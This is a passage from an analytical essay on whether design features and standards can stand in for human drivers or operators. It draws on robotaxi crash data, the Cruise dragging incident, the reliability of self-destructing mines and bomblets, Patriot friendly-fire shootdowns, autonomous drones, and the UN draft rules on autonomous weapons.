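Together these ratings determine how strictly engineers must design and check the parts involved. The strictest level is ASIL D (for "automotive safety integrity level"), followed by C, B and A. QM, or "quality management", ranks below A and requires no special safety measures under the standard. The standard sets out the levels in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings when each is at least 1. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

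Suppose a lane-keeping system sometimes lets the car drift slowly out of its lane, and engineers rate this hazard S2 for severity and E3 for exposure. An attentive driver can easily steer back, so they rate its controllability C1. The total is 6, which requires only QM (ordinary quality management). Without a driver, the controllability rating becomes C3, the total rises to 8, and the same drift requires ASIL B. On a busy road where the drift could kill someone, removing the driver raises the requirement from ASIL B to ASIL D.

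| Slow drift out of the lane | Attentive driver (C1) | No driver (C3) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury, medium exposure (S2, E3) | QM | ASIL B |
| Possibly fatal injury, high exposure (S3, E4) | ASIL B | ASIL D |

Removing an attentive driver therefore raises the required design strictness by two levels. This usefully accounts for the loss of the driver, but engineers assign the ratings by judgment, so meeting ASIL D does not show that a design prevents as many crashes as the driver would have.

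### Why two standards no longer fit together

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and assumes the specification is safe. If nobody specified that a car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed does not count as a malfunction. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun.

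Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* why this division works only with a driver. They developed the safety method for BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In ordinary lane-keeping, even a driver holding the wheel cannot control a violent swerve, so preventing one requires an ASIL D safeguard. Engineers can provide it by limiting the steering force, which takes no cameras or machine learning. They leave gentle drifts to the driver. Under ISO 21448 they might then accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can confirm.

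Without a driver, the car must also prevent the gentle drifts, and a limit on steering force cannot do that. The perception software has to prevent them instead, so it must meet very strict requirements for both malfunctions and performance. Under ISO 26262, engineers should fix every error they find, but no perception system detects every pedestrian in every condition. ISO 21448 allows for such errors at some rate. Under that standard, developers divide an acceptable risk for the whole car among its components, but Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this.

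Werling and colleagues' own method relies on redundancy and statistics. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate the sensors' failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing only the car as a whole would take about 100 times as much data to support the same figure.

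The saving depends on failures being independent, which they were not in Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions. Cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so their failures are more likely to be independent. But if one encounter in 10,000 defeated all three at once, the true failure rate would be ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case.

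### A fallback instead of a driver

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues keep the idea of controllability but apply it to the car's own fallback, and divide it into two qualities. *Transferability* is the car's ability to switch from its main driving software to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new dangers. *Predictability* is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

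The fallback usually ends in a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. Shinde and colleagues grade transferability from T0 (a seamless transition) to T3 (no workable fallback). They compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade that evidence supports in a particular place. A truck designed to pull over reliably might be graded T1 on most roads, but on a bridge without a shoulder it might only be able to stop in traffic, which is T2. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, gather more evidence or keep the truck off such bridges.

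For a driverless vehicle, this is a better question than how a driver would react. But the proposal is still only a way to organise evidence. Shinde and colleagues leave the pass marks for each grade to be set for each kind of vehicle and road, and no standards body has to adopt them.

A fallback also has to take over when the car leaves its operating domain. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers have traditionally relied on a human to keep a machine within its limits, as when a pilot decides not to fly in a storm. A driverless car has to enforce those limits itself, and respond safely if sudden flooding or a closed road puts it outside them. Abbaspour and colleagues show how easily designers can underrate this task. In their example, software wrongly concludes that a road is suitable for hands-off driving, but the hazard rates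 only QM because a driver remains responsible. In a driverless car, the same software might be the only safeguard against driving on an unsuitable road.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. They had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

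There were 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. With so few crashes, chance could have affected this figure. By the standard Poisson method for rare events, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, which would be a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. Even if Waymo's benchmark were three times too high, the expected number would be about 19, and 3 crashes would still be a reduction of about 84%.

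The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

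An independent study helps explain the weaker result for rear-end crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the two-vehicle crashes they counted, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of hitting others from behind was 91% lower than human drivers' rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front much more easily than it can stop the driver behind from hitting it, though braking more predictably might help.

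Overall, Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged this possible in only 159 of 736 cases across all companies. The test was subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree.

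Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on which crashes are reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with human drivers of newer cars, which have better driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

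### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes, which it assumes are 32% of the total, and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, without either adjustment. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's method shows 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, and theirs shows 76% fewer. Both methods therefore find a reduction, though its exact size is debatable.

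Both analyses leave out freeways. None of the cities has much snow, so good results there don't show that the cars would be safe in a Minneapolis winter. Some results are also based on too few crashes to interpret. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but this was based on only three crashes, and Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

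Waymo accepts that deaths are still too rare to judge. Its cars have driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough if there were no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not to blame, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash.

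A more basic limitation is that the benchmark is an average of human drivers that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey likewise called the cars safer "on a limited scale" than drivers who can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. To show that design fully compensates for the missing driver, researchers would need to compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo does this in simulations, but says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

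A collision in January 2026 shows how hard it is to compare driverless cars with human drivers. A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the model covers only reactions after the child appeared, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing children arriving at school.

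An attentive driver would need a serious-crash rate less than a sixth of the average driver's to match even the least favourable end of Waymo's range. Some drivers may meet that high standard. The safety evidence that Waymo's design compensates for the missing driver is therefore strong, though indirect, on city streets in good weather.

### Services that kept a person on board

The best way to measure what a human supervisor adds would be to run the same cars on the same streets with and without one. No company has published such a comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) comes closest, with a study of crashes in San Francisco. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as cars driven by Uber drivers. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, and driverless Cruise cars crashed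 more often.

These figures do not show that the safety drivers were useless. The Uber figures come from 2020, when the pandemic had emptied many streets, and the driverless figures come from 2022 and 2023. Companies also remove safety drivers once they think the software is good enough, so the supervised cars were probably running worse software. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to support a conclusion about safety. However, the opposite results for Waymo and Cruise suggest that the quality of a company's design matters more than whether its cars are driverless.

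Tesla launched its Austin robotaxis in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. It had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or 57,000 miles per crash. It calls this almost nine times the human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. But the human rate leaves out many minor crashes of the kind Tesla had to report, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

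Tesla's total had risen only to 18 by June 2026, but the news site Electrek attributed this to how little the cars were driving. More importantly, as Electrek had noted in an earlier article, nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. Without a log of interventions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record is due to the software and how much to the monitors.

Waymo's record has a smaller version of the same problem, because Waymo says its remote staff are part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash figures come from cars that occasionally receive human advice, so they do not show how the cars would perform without it.

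### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. According to Koopman and Widen, the car then lost track of the woman, started to pull over to the side of the road, and dragged her underneath it. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It moved about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph.

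The car pulled over as its minimal risk manoeuvre, which is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road. In this case, pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the car could not detect whether anyone was. The valves at Fukushima failed in a similar way, closing as designed in response to a break that had not happened. A driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have kept the car still and got out to look. Remote staff might have checked through the cameras instead, but only if the car had stayed still until they could.

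Koopman and Widen reject Cruise's claim that the crash was a freak event nobody could have foreseen, and they have the better argument. The exact sequence was extremely unlikely, but designers could have foreseen that a car might hit a person and then lose sight of them. They could have written a rule against moving off until the car has located anyone it has hit, without predicting what the other driver would do.

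In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. That fixed the fault, though staying put can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. The company's response to regulators did it more damage. California suspended its permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business. Investigators could trace the manoeuvre to its designers, but only after the company's own account had proved unreliable.

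### When every car asks at once

Waymo later explained that the requests behind its backlog in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 had begun as a precaution when its service was new. Such requests cause little trouble when the fleet is small and only an isolated traffic signal is broken, but in a blackout many cars send them at once.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how suddenly this can overwhelm the staff. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 140 a minute between them. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, and most get an immediate answer. If a blackout then makes 1,000 of those cars ask every five minutes, the total rises to about 233 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 93 a minute. After ten minutes, about 930 requests are waiting, and a new one takes almost seven minutes to reach a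 person. Any system with a fixed number of helpers has some rate of requests above which the queue keeps growing.

The mechanism was foreseeable. Robotaxis had already become stranded in groups several times. In one case the company blamed a concert for overloading the mobile network, even though the cars were stranded elsewhere. Koopman and Widen discussed that case in 2024 and asked what would happen if an earthquake or another disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals. Part of the answer came with the blackout more than a year later.

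Waymo suspended its service during the blackout. Its later fix, giving the cars information about regional power cuts, is reasonable as long as that information can reach them. If a disaster also cut communications, the cars would need a default behavior that works without outside help.

Waymo's crash statistics include a collision with one of its stopped cars, but not the delay when that car holds up an ambulance. By 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but each took emergency workers' time.

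### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year, with no children injured.

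Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its cars should behave better around buses. Cameras on Austin's buses kept recording violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, opened its own inquiry.

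Unlike the dragging in San Francisco, a stopped school bus is an everyday situation with a rule that learner drivers know. By Koch and Wellbrock's test, the rule seems ideal for automatic enforcement, because the lights are visible, the law is fairly clear and the car has time to stop. But the cars failed to apply it reliably to real buses, seen at various angles and distances and with their doors at different stages of opening, which was harder than writing the rule into the specification.

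Human help can also fail. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in January and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car had detected its uncertainty and requested the right information, as designers want a runtime monitor to do, but the safeguard still depended on one person reading the scene correctly from a distance.

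It is unclear how these cars compare with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered, so the 19 cases do not give a failure rate. The cases show that a fleet with an excellent injury record can still repeatedly break a rule meant to prevent a rare and terrible accident.

### Finding faults after release

Waymo says it checks each new software version against set criteria before release, then uses crash data to see whether those checks work. In all three cases, though, the decisive evidence of a fault came after release. The company could then correct the whole fleet at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers. But when a fix is inadequate, as with the school-bus update, every car still has the same fault.

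Crash totals are a slow way to detect that an update has made the cars less safe. Waymo's published results combine many software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million more in the next six months. At its overall rate, Waymo would expect about one serious-injury crash in 100 million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, there would be about two, and nobody could tell the difference from chance. Waymo therefore has to watch for warning signs that occur more often than serious crashes, such as hard braking, traffic violations and complaints from bus drivers or firefighters.

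Outsiders have much less data to work with. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records, but these covered only 977 incidents, and parts of the accounts were often blacked out. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage and Waymo's competitors release little or none. Reading each account by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow. The researchers want companies to report their mileage every month for each location, and to state whether a person was supervising in the car or remotely. Until companies do this, the strong evidence for Waymo's cars will be of little use in judging other companies' cars.

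## The record of weapons that act without an operator

Waymo can change the software in every car when it finds a fault, but an army can't change mines it has already scattered across a desert, so it has to rely on what its engineers built in. The people who later clear the ground can count the devices that failed and compare their reliability in the field with the reliability expected from tests.

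### Mines with a timer

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets design features replace supervision. Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must normally mark, fence and monitor the minefield, unless the mines destroy and disable themselves to a set standard. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always meet that standard, because nobody can fence the minefield. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must disable enough of the rest that at most one mine in a thousand still functions after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable 99 of every 100 of them.

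American scatterable mines were supposed to be far more reliable. Soldiers set them to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the Pentagon put this mechanism's reliability at 99.99%. It had tested almost 67,000 mines on a proving ground over 14 years, and none remained live. That is more than enough failure-free trials to support the 99.99% figure under the zero-failure formula.

*Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, compared the claim with experience in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines. If the claim was right, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 of them.

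In a letter to GAO, the Pentagon called the contractor's data questionable. The contractor had listed 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. Even without those 746, the contractor's count is 1,231 duds, about 100 times the expected number. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative figures, and that the Pentagon's own manager for mines had visited the clearance work and judged the records thorough and accurate. Some Pentagon experts suggested that troops had misused the mines, or had used many thousands more than they reported.

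According to the reported counts, at least 1.7% of the mines failed to self-destruct. That is about 170 times the advertised rate but well within the protocol's 10% limit, which would have allowed nearly 12,000 failures. Nobody knows whether the mines met the one-in-a-thousand limit, because the contractor's figures do not include how many could still function. A mine with a dead battery no longer works as designed, but it still contains explosive. Clearance workers believed that some mines had gone off with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

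Other military documents gave lower reliability figures than 99.99%. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of the RAAM at over 7% with one fuze and over 10% with another. An Army manual stated that 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and service manuals warned that reliability falls on sand, slopes and snow. In Kuwait, the wind buried some mines and uncovered others.

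A weapon's time limit also protects only people who know where the weapon is. An Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines without recording them, and ground units later discovered they were moving through the minefields. Military records attribute no American casualties to American mines, though the cause of some casualties is unknown.

### Bomblets with a second fuze

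The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. An artillery shell releases 49 of them in the air, and each should explode when it hits the ground. If one does not, a backup fuse that burns for a few seconds should set it off. During the talks that led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had a backup fuse like this or that failed less than 1% of the time. The M85 was the model for this approach.

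In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared a large Norwegian trial of the M85 bomblet with sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired it in 2006. At each site, they used shell remains to work out how many bomblets had fallen, then counted the duds.

| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian trial, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, first site | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
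| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers found these sites through reports of unexploded bomblets, so a site where everything had exploded could not have entered the sample. They did not claim that 10% was the average for the whole war. But this selection cannot easily explain the gap. If bomblets failed independently at the trial's rate, only about one shell in 60,000 would leave six or more duds. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly. Counting those shells at the third site would have raised its rate from 12.2% to 25%.

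The trial was a poor guide partly because it hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The Norwegian range was flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked. Of the 9,408 bomblets, only 35 needed the self-destruct mechanism as a backup after arming and hitting the ground, and it worked in 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

The backup and the fuze also used the same detonator, and both needed the bomblet to arm itself on the way down. In the trial, 95 of the 104 duds had never armed, so neither mechanism could have set them off. The designers had built in these shared dependencies, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs had failed together by accident.

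Firing conditions also affected the failure rate. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, the failure rate rose to 1.47% at the highest charge, and some guns, including Israeli ones, can use an even stronger charge. Age, rough handling and mistakes under stress may cause more failures. King and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed in Lebanon. Conditions there were fairly good, with mostly hard ground, well-kept ammunition and professional gunners who were not under fire.

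Users and manufacturers responded in several ways. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. When a later trial gave 2.3%, the defence ministry combined the two sets of results and reported 1.9%. Switzerland pointed to modifications in its own version, but King and colleagues argued that these would not affect most causes of failure. Some sources quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, a much narrower measure than the total dud rate. Tests showed that rough handling could arm and detonate even an unarmed bomblet, so the narrower figure understates the danger to farmers and others who might disturb one.

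Investigators can calculate a failure rate for a single field by counting the shells, despite another objection that any such calculation needs Israel's firing records. Those records are needed for a rate covering all of Lebanon. Readers might also discount the study because it came from Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation that opposed exempting these bomblets, though one of the study's three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute. The M85 did fail less often than older American bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism, but the reason may be either the mechanism or better manufacturing.

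The treaty did not exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms, according to Norwegian People's Aid. The group's *Notice of Re-release*, which accompanies a new edition of the study, disputes that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Even at that rate, the estimated four million bomblets of all types that Israel fired into Lebanon would have left 40,000 duds.

### How far timers and fuzes bear on AI

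These weapons contain no AI, and many of their failures have no equivalent in software. Software does not corrode, and its makers can record what it does and correct its faults. The M85's tenfold gap therefore does not show how much worse an AI weapon would perform in combat than in tests.

The trial misled people because its nearly 10,000 firings seemed like strong evidence for the self-destruct mechanism but tested it only 35 times. Designers of a runtime monitor can make the same mistake if they count hours of operation instead of the times the monitor had to act. Software that has to tell a tank from a bulldozer also depends on far more features of its surroundings than a burning delay does, so there is more that a trial can leave out.

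Even a timer that works perfectly limits only how long a mine is dangerous, so a mine that kills a child in its first hour still meets the protocol's standard.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft

Crews operate Patriot air defence missiles, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq their control was often nominal. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

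The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used the aircraft's flight path and its lack of reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The Tornado's descent fitted the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq had only some of them. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not show.

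The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area. They followed their rules and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

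*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the jet's transponder for the shootdown. The Ministry of Defence listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the weapon system's broad criteria for identifying missiles, its crew's training and the way planners had routed the aircraft. The British explanation is more useful to a designer because transponders sometimes fail, and a system that can mistake any descending aircraft without a working one for a missile has too little protection against that failure.

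After this shooting, commanders added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the check failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired and destroyed the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, considered this unfair hindsight.

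### Conditions the designers had not planned for

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks a nearly autonomous system made sense there. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many kinds of aircraft, where mistakes in identification are much more likely. Using the automatic mode in these new conditions was a case of distribution shift, even though the system did not learn.

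The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in Iraq and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot also hit two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,500 flights. Those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered missiles. Testers would need about 61,000 error-free flights, under conditions like those in the war, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate per flight was below one in 20,500.

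The Army had already seen the software misclassify aircraft in a series of operational tests, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors but never tested whether they could. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened crews' skill at following other air traffic.

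An earlier Patriot accident had a similar cause. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error grew while one battery ran for a long time without a restart, and the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) notes that specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for that long. Ding argues that such accidents begin in software development, when contractors hear too little from the people who will use the system.

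After 2003, the U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. British commanders called for every aircraft's transponder to be checked after take-off and for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, repairing the identification system and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.

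Giving operators more control was hard. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a new command post, which was meant to give crews more complete information. Hawley found that errors like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test, partly because the crews had not learned to use the new system well. The Army had also spent years designing the operators' job so that they had little to decide.

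### Patriot against ballistic missiles

Patriot did much better at its main task, stopping ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

This task was narrow because commanders had chosen the areas to defend, and the incoming missiles followed predictable paths and carried no people. The missiles were also fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. A person would not have had time to manage each step, which is why Wood objects to any rule that would outlaw missile defence.

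By the zero-failure formula, nine successes show only that the failure rate was below about 28%. They also measure how well Patriot destroyed real missiles, whereas the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false missile detection. Patriot had a firmly limited task but operated in airspace without firm limits. Corridors that kept friendly aircraft out of its way would have helped limit the airspace too, without asking a crew to catch the software's mistakes in seconds.

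### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who steers by video. Jamming often breaks the link during the last part of the flight, so both Ukraine and Russia have used drones that can finish the attack without one. Typically the pilot marks a target, and image-recognition software follows it and steers the drone into it. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. During that time it is an off-the-loop weapon, but a person has already chosen the particular vehicle it will hit.

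This is closer to a guided missile than to Wood's anti-tank weapon, which searches for its own target. That depends, however, on what designers program the drone to do when it loses sight of the vehicle. The drone stays within the pilot's decision if it then crashes or destroys itself, but not if it looks for another target of the same type, which may also keep it flying for much longer than 18 seconds.

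Some drones may already act without an operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian model, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. The same year, Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June attack on Russian air bases had lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. Both statements come from one side in the war, and they describe what the drones could do, but not how often they did it or how often they made mistakes. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen a target on its own.

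There is very little public evidence about how well such weapons work. Manufacturers and military units may describe successful strikes, but neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published how many drones finished an attack alone, how many hit the intended target and what the others hit. Wreckage seldom shows whether a person was still steering at the end. King and colleagues could count shells and duds in a Lebanese olive grove, and the Tornado investigators had a flight recorder and witnesses, but a drone that strikes the wrong car usually destroys its own camera and computer. Unless it has already sent back a record of what its software identified, an investigator may find little more than a burnt-out vehicle.

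## How laws and international texts divide control between designers and operators

When a drone destroys the evidence of its own mistake, the rules for building and launching it may be the only controls left to examine. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also sets the self-destruct standard for mines. They have agreed on a text but not on whether it will be legally binding. The European Union and Britain have gone further by passing laws on civil systems, and the American military has an internal directive.

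### The United Nations draft of December 2025

The convention's Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft of possible treaty elements. In the 18 December version, *Rolling text* (2025), the group called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. It gave a non-exhaustive list of five measures states should use to ensure such judgement and control.

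| Measure | When people would exercise it |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Before launch, and possibly during the attack |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Before launch |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | At the design stage, or when a person approves a change |
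| Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | At the design stage, during the attack, or both |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Before launch |

Most of these limits are set at deployment. A commander could meet them by sending Wood's anti-tank weapon into a marked area for an hour, with permission to strike twice.

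The "and/or" in the fourth measure lets a state comply by keeping a link through which someone can switch the weapon off, building in a mechanism such as a timer, or doing both. A weapon with a timer and no link is an off-the-loop system, so the draft allows a design feature to replace an operator who can intervene.

There is a practical case for this, because an enemy can jam a radio link but not a timer, and a rule that required a working link would exclude many weapons that operate underwater. But a weapon set for an hour will keep searching even if its commander hears after ten minutes that refugees are entering the area. Unlike the mine protocol, the draft also sets no maximum failure rate for the mechanism, and it does not define "timely".

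The draft separately requires precautions in attack, and the ICRC holds that a self-deactivation mechanism alone does not fulfil the duty to cancel an attack. On that reading, an army that follows the fourth measure could still break the law.

The third measure does not ban learning in the field. It mentions real-time machine learning only as one way a system might change its mission parameters. A weapon that adjusted how it recognises a tank could start attacking different vehicles while its area, time limit and type of target stayed the same. Another paragraph calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect target identification, but such a review suits a new software version better than a weapon that changes during a mission.

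The phrase "military objects" is also unclear. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets it as covering only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. An army may also attack a civilian bus while it is carrying soldiers, but the bus regains its protection when it returns to civilian use. Limits set in advance work poorly for such targets, because a target's status can change between launch and strike. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction, and the ICRC asked governments to put it back.

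### When a person has already chosen the target

The measures apply only to weapons that fit the text's definition. In its final report of September 2026, the group defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can identify a target, select it and attack it with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

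Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that a "specific group" must be one the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. If they have chosen only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the definition still covers the system.

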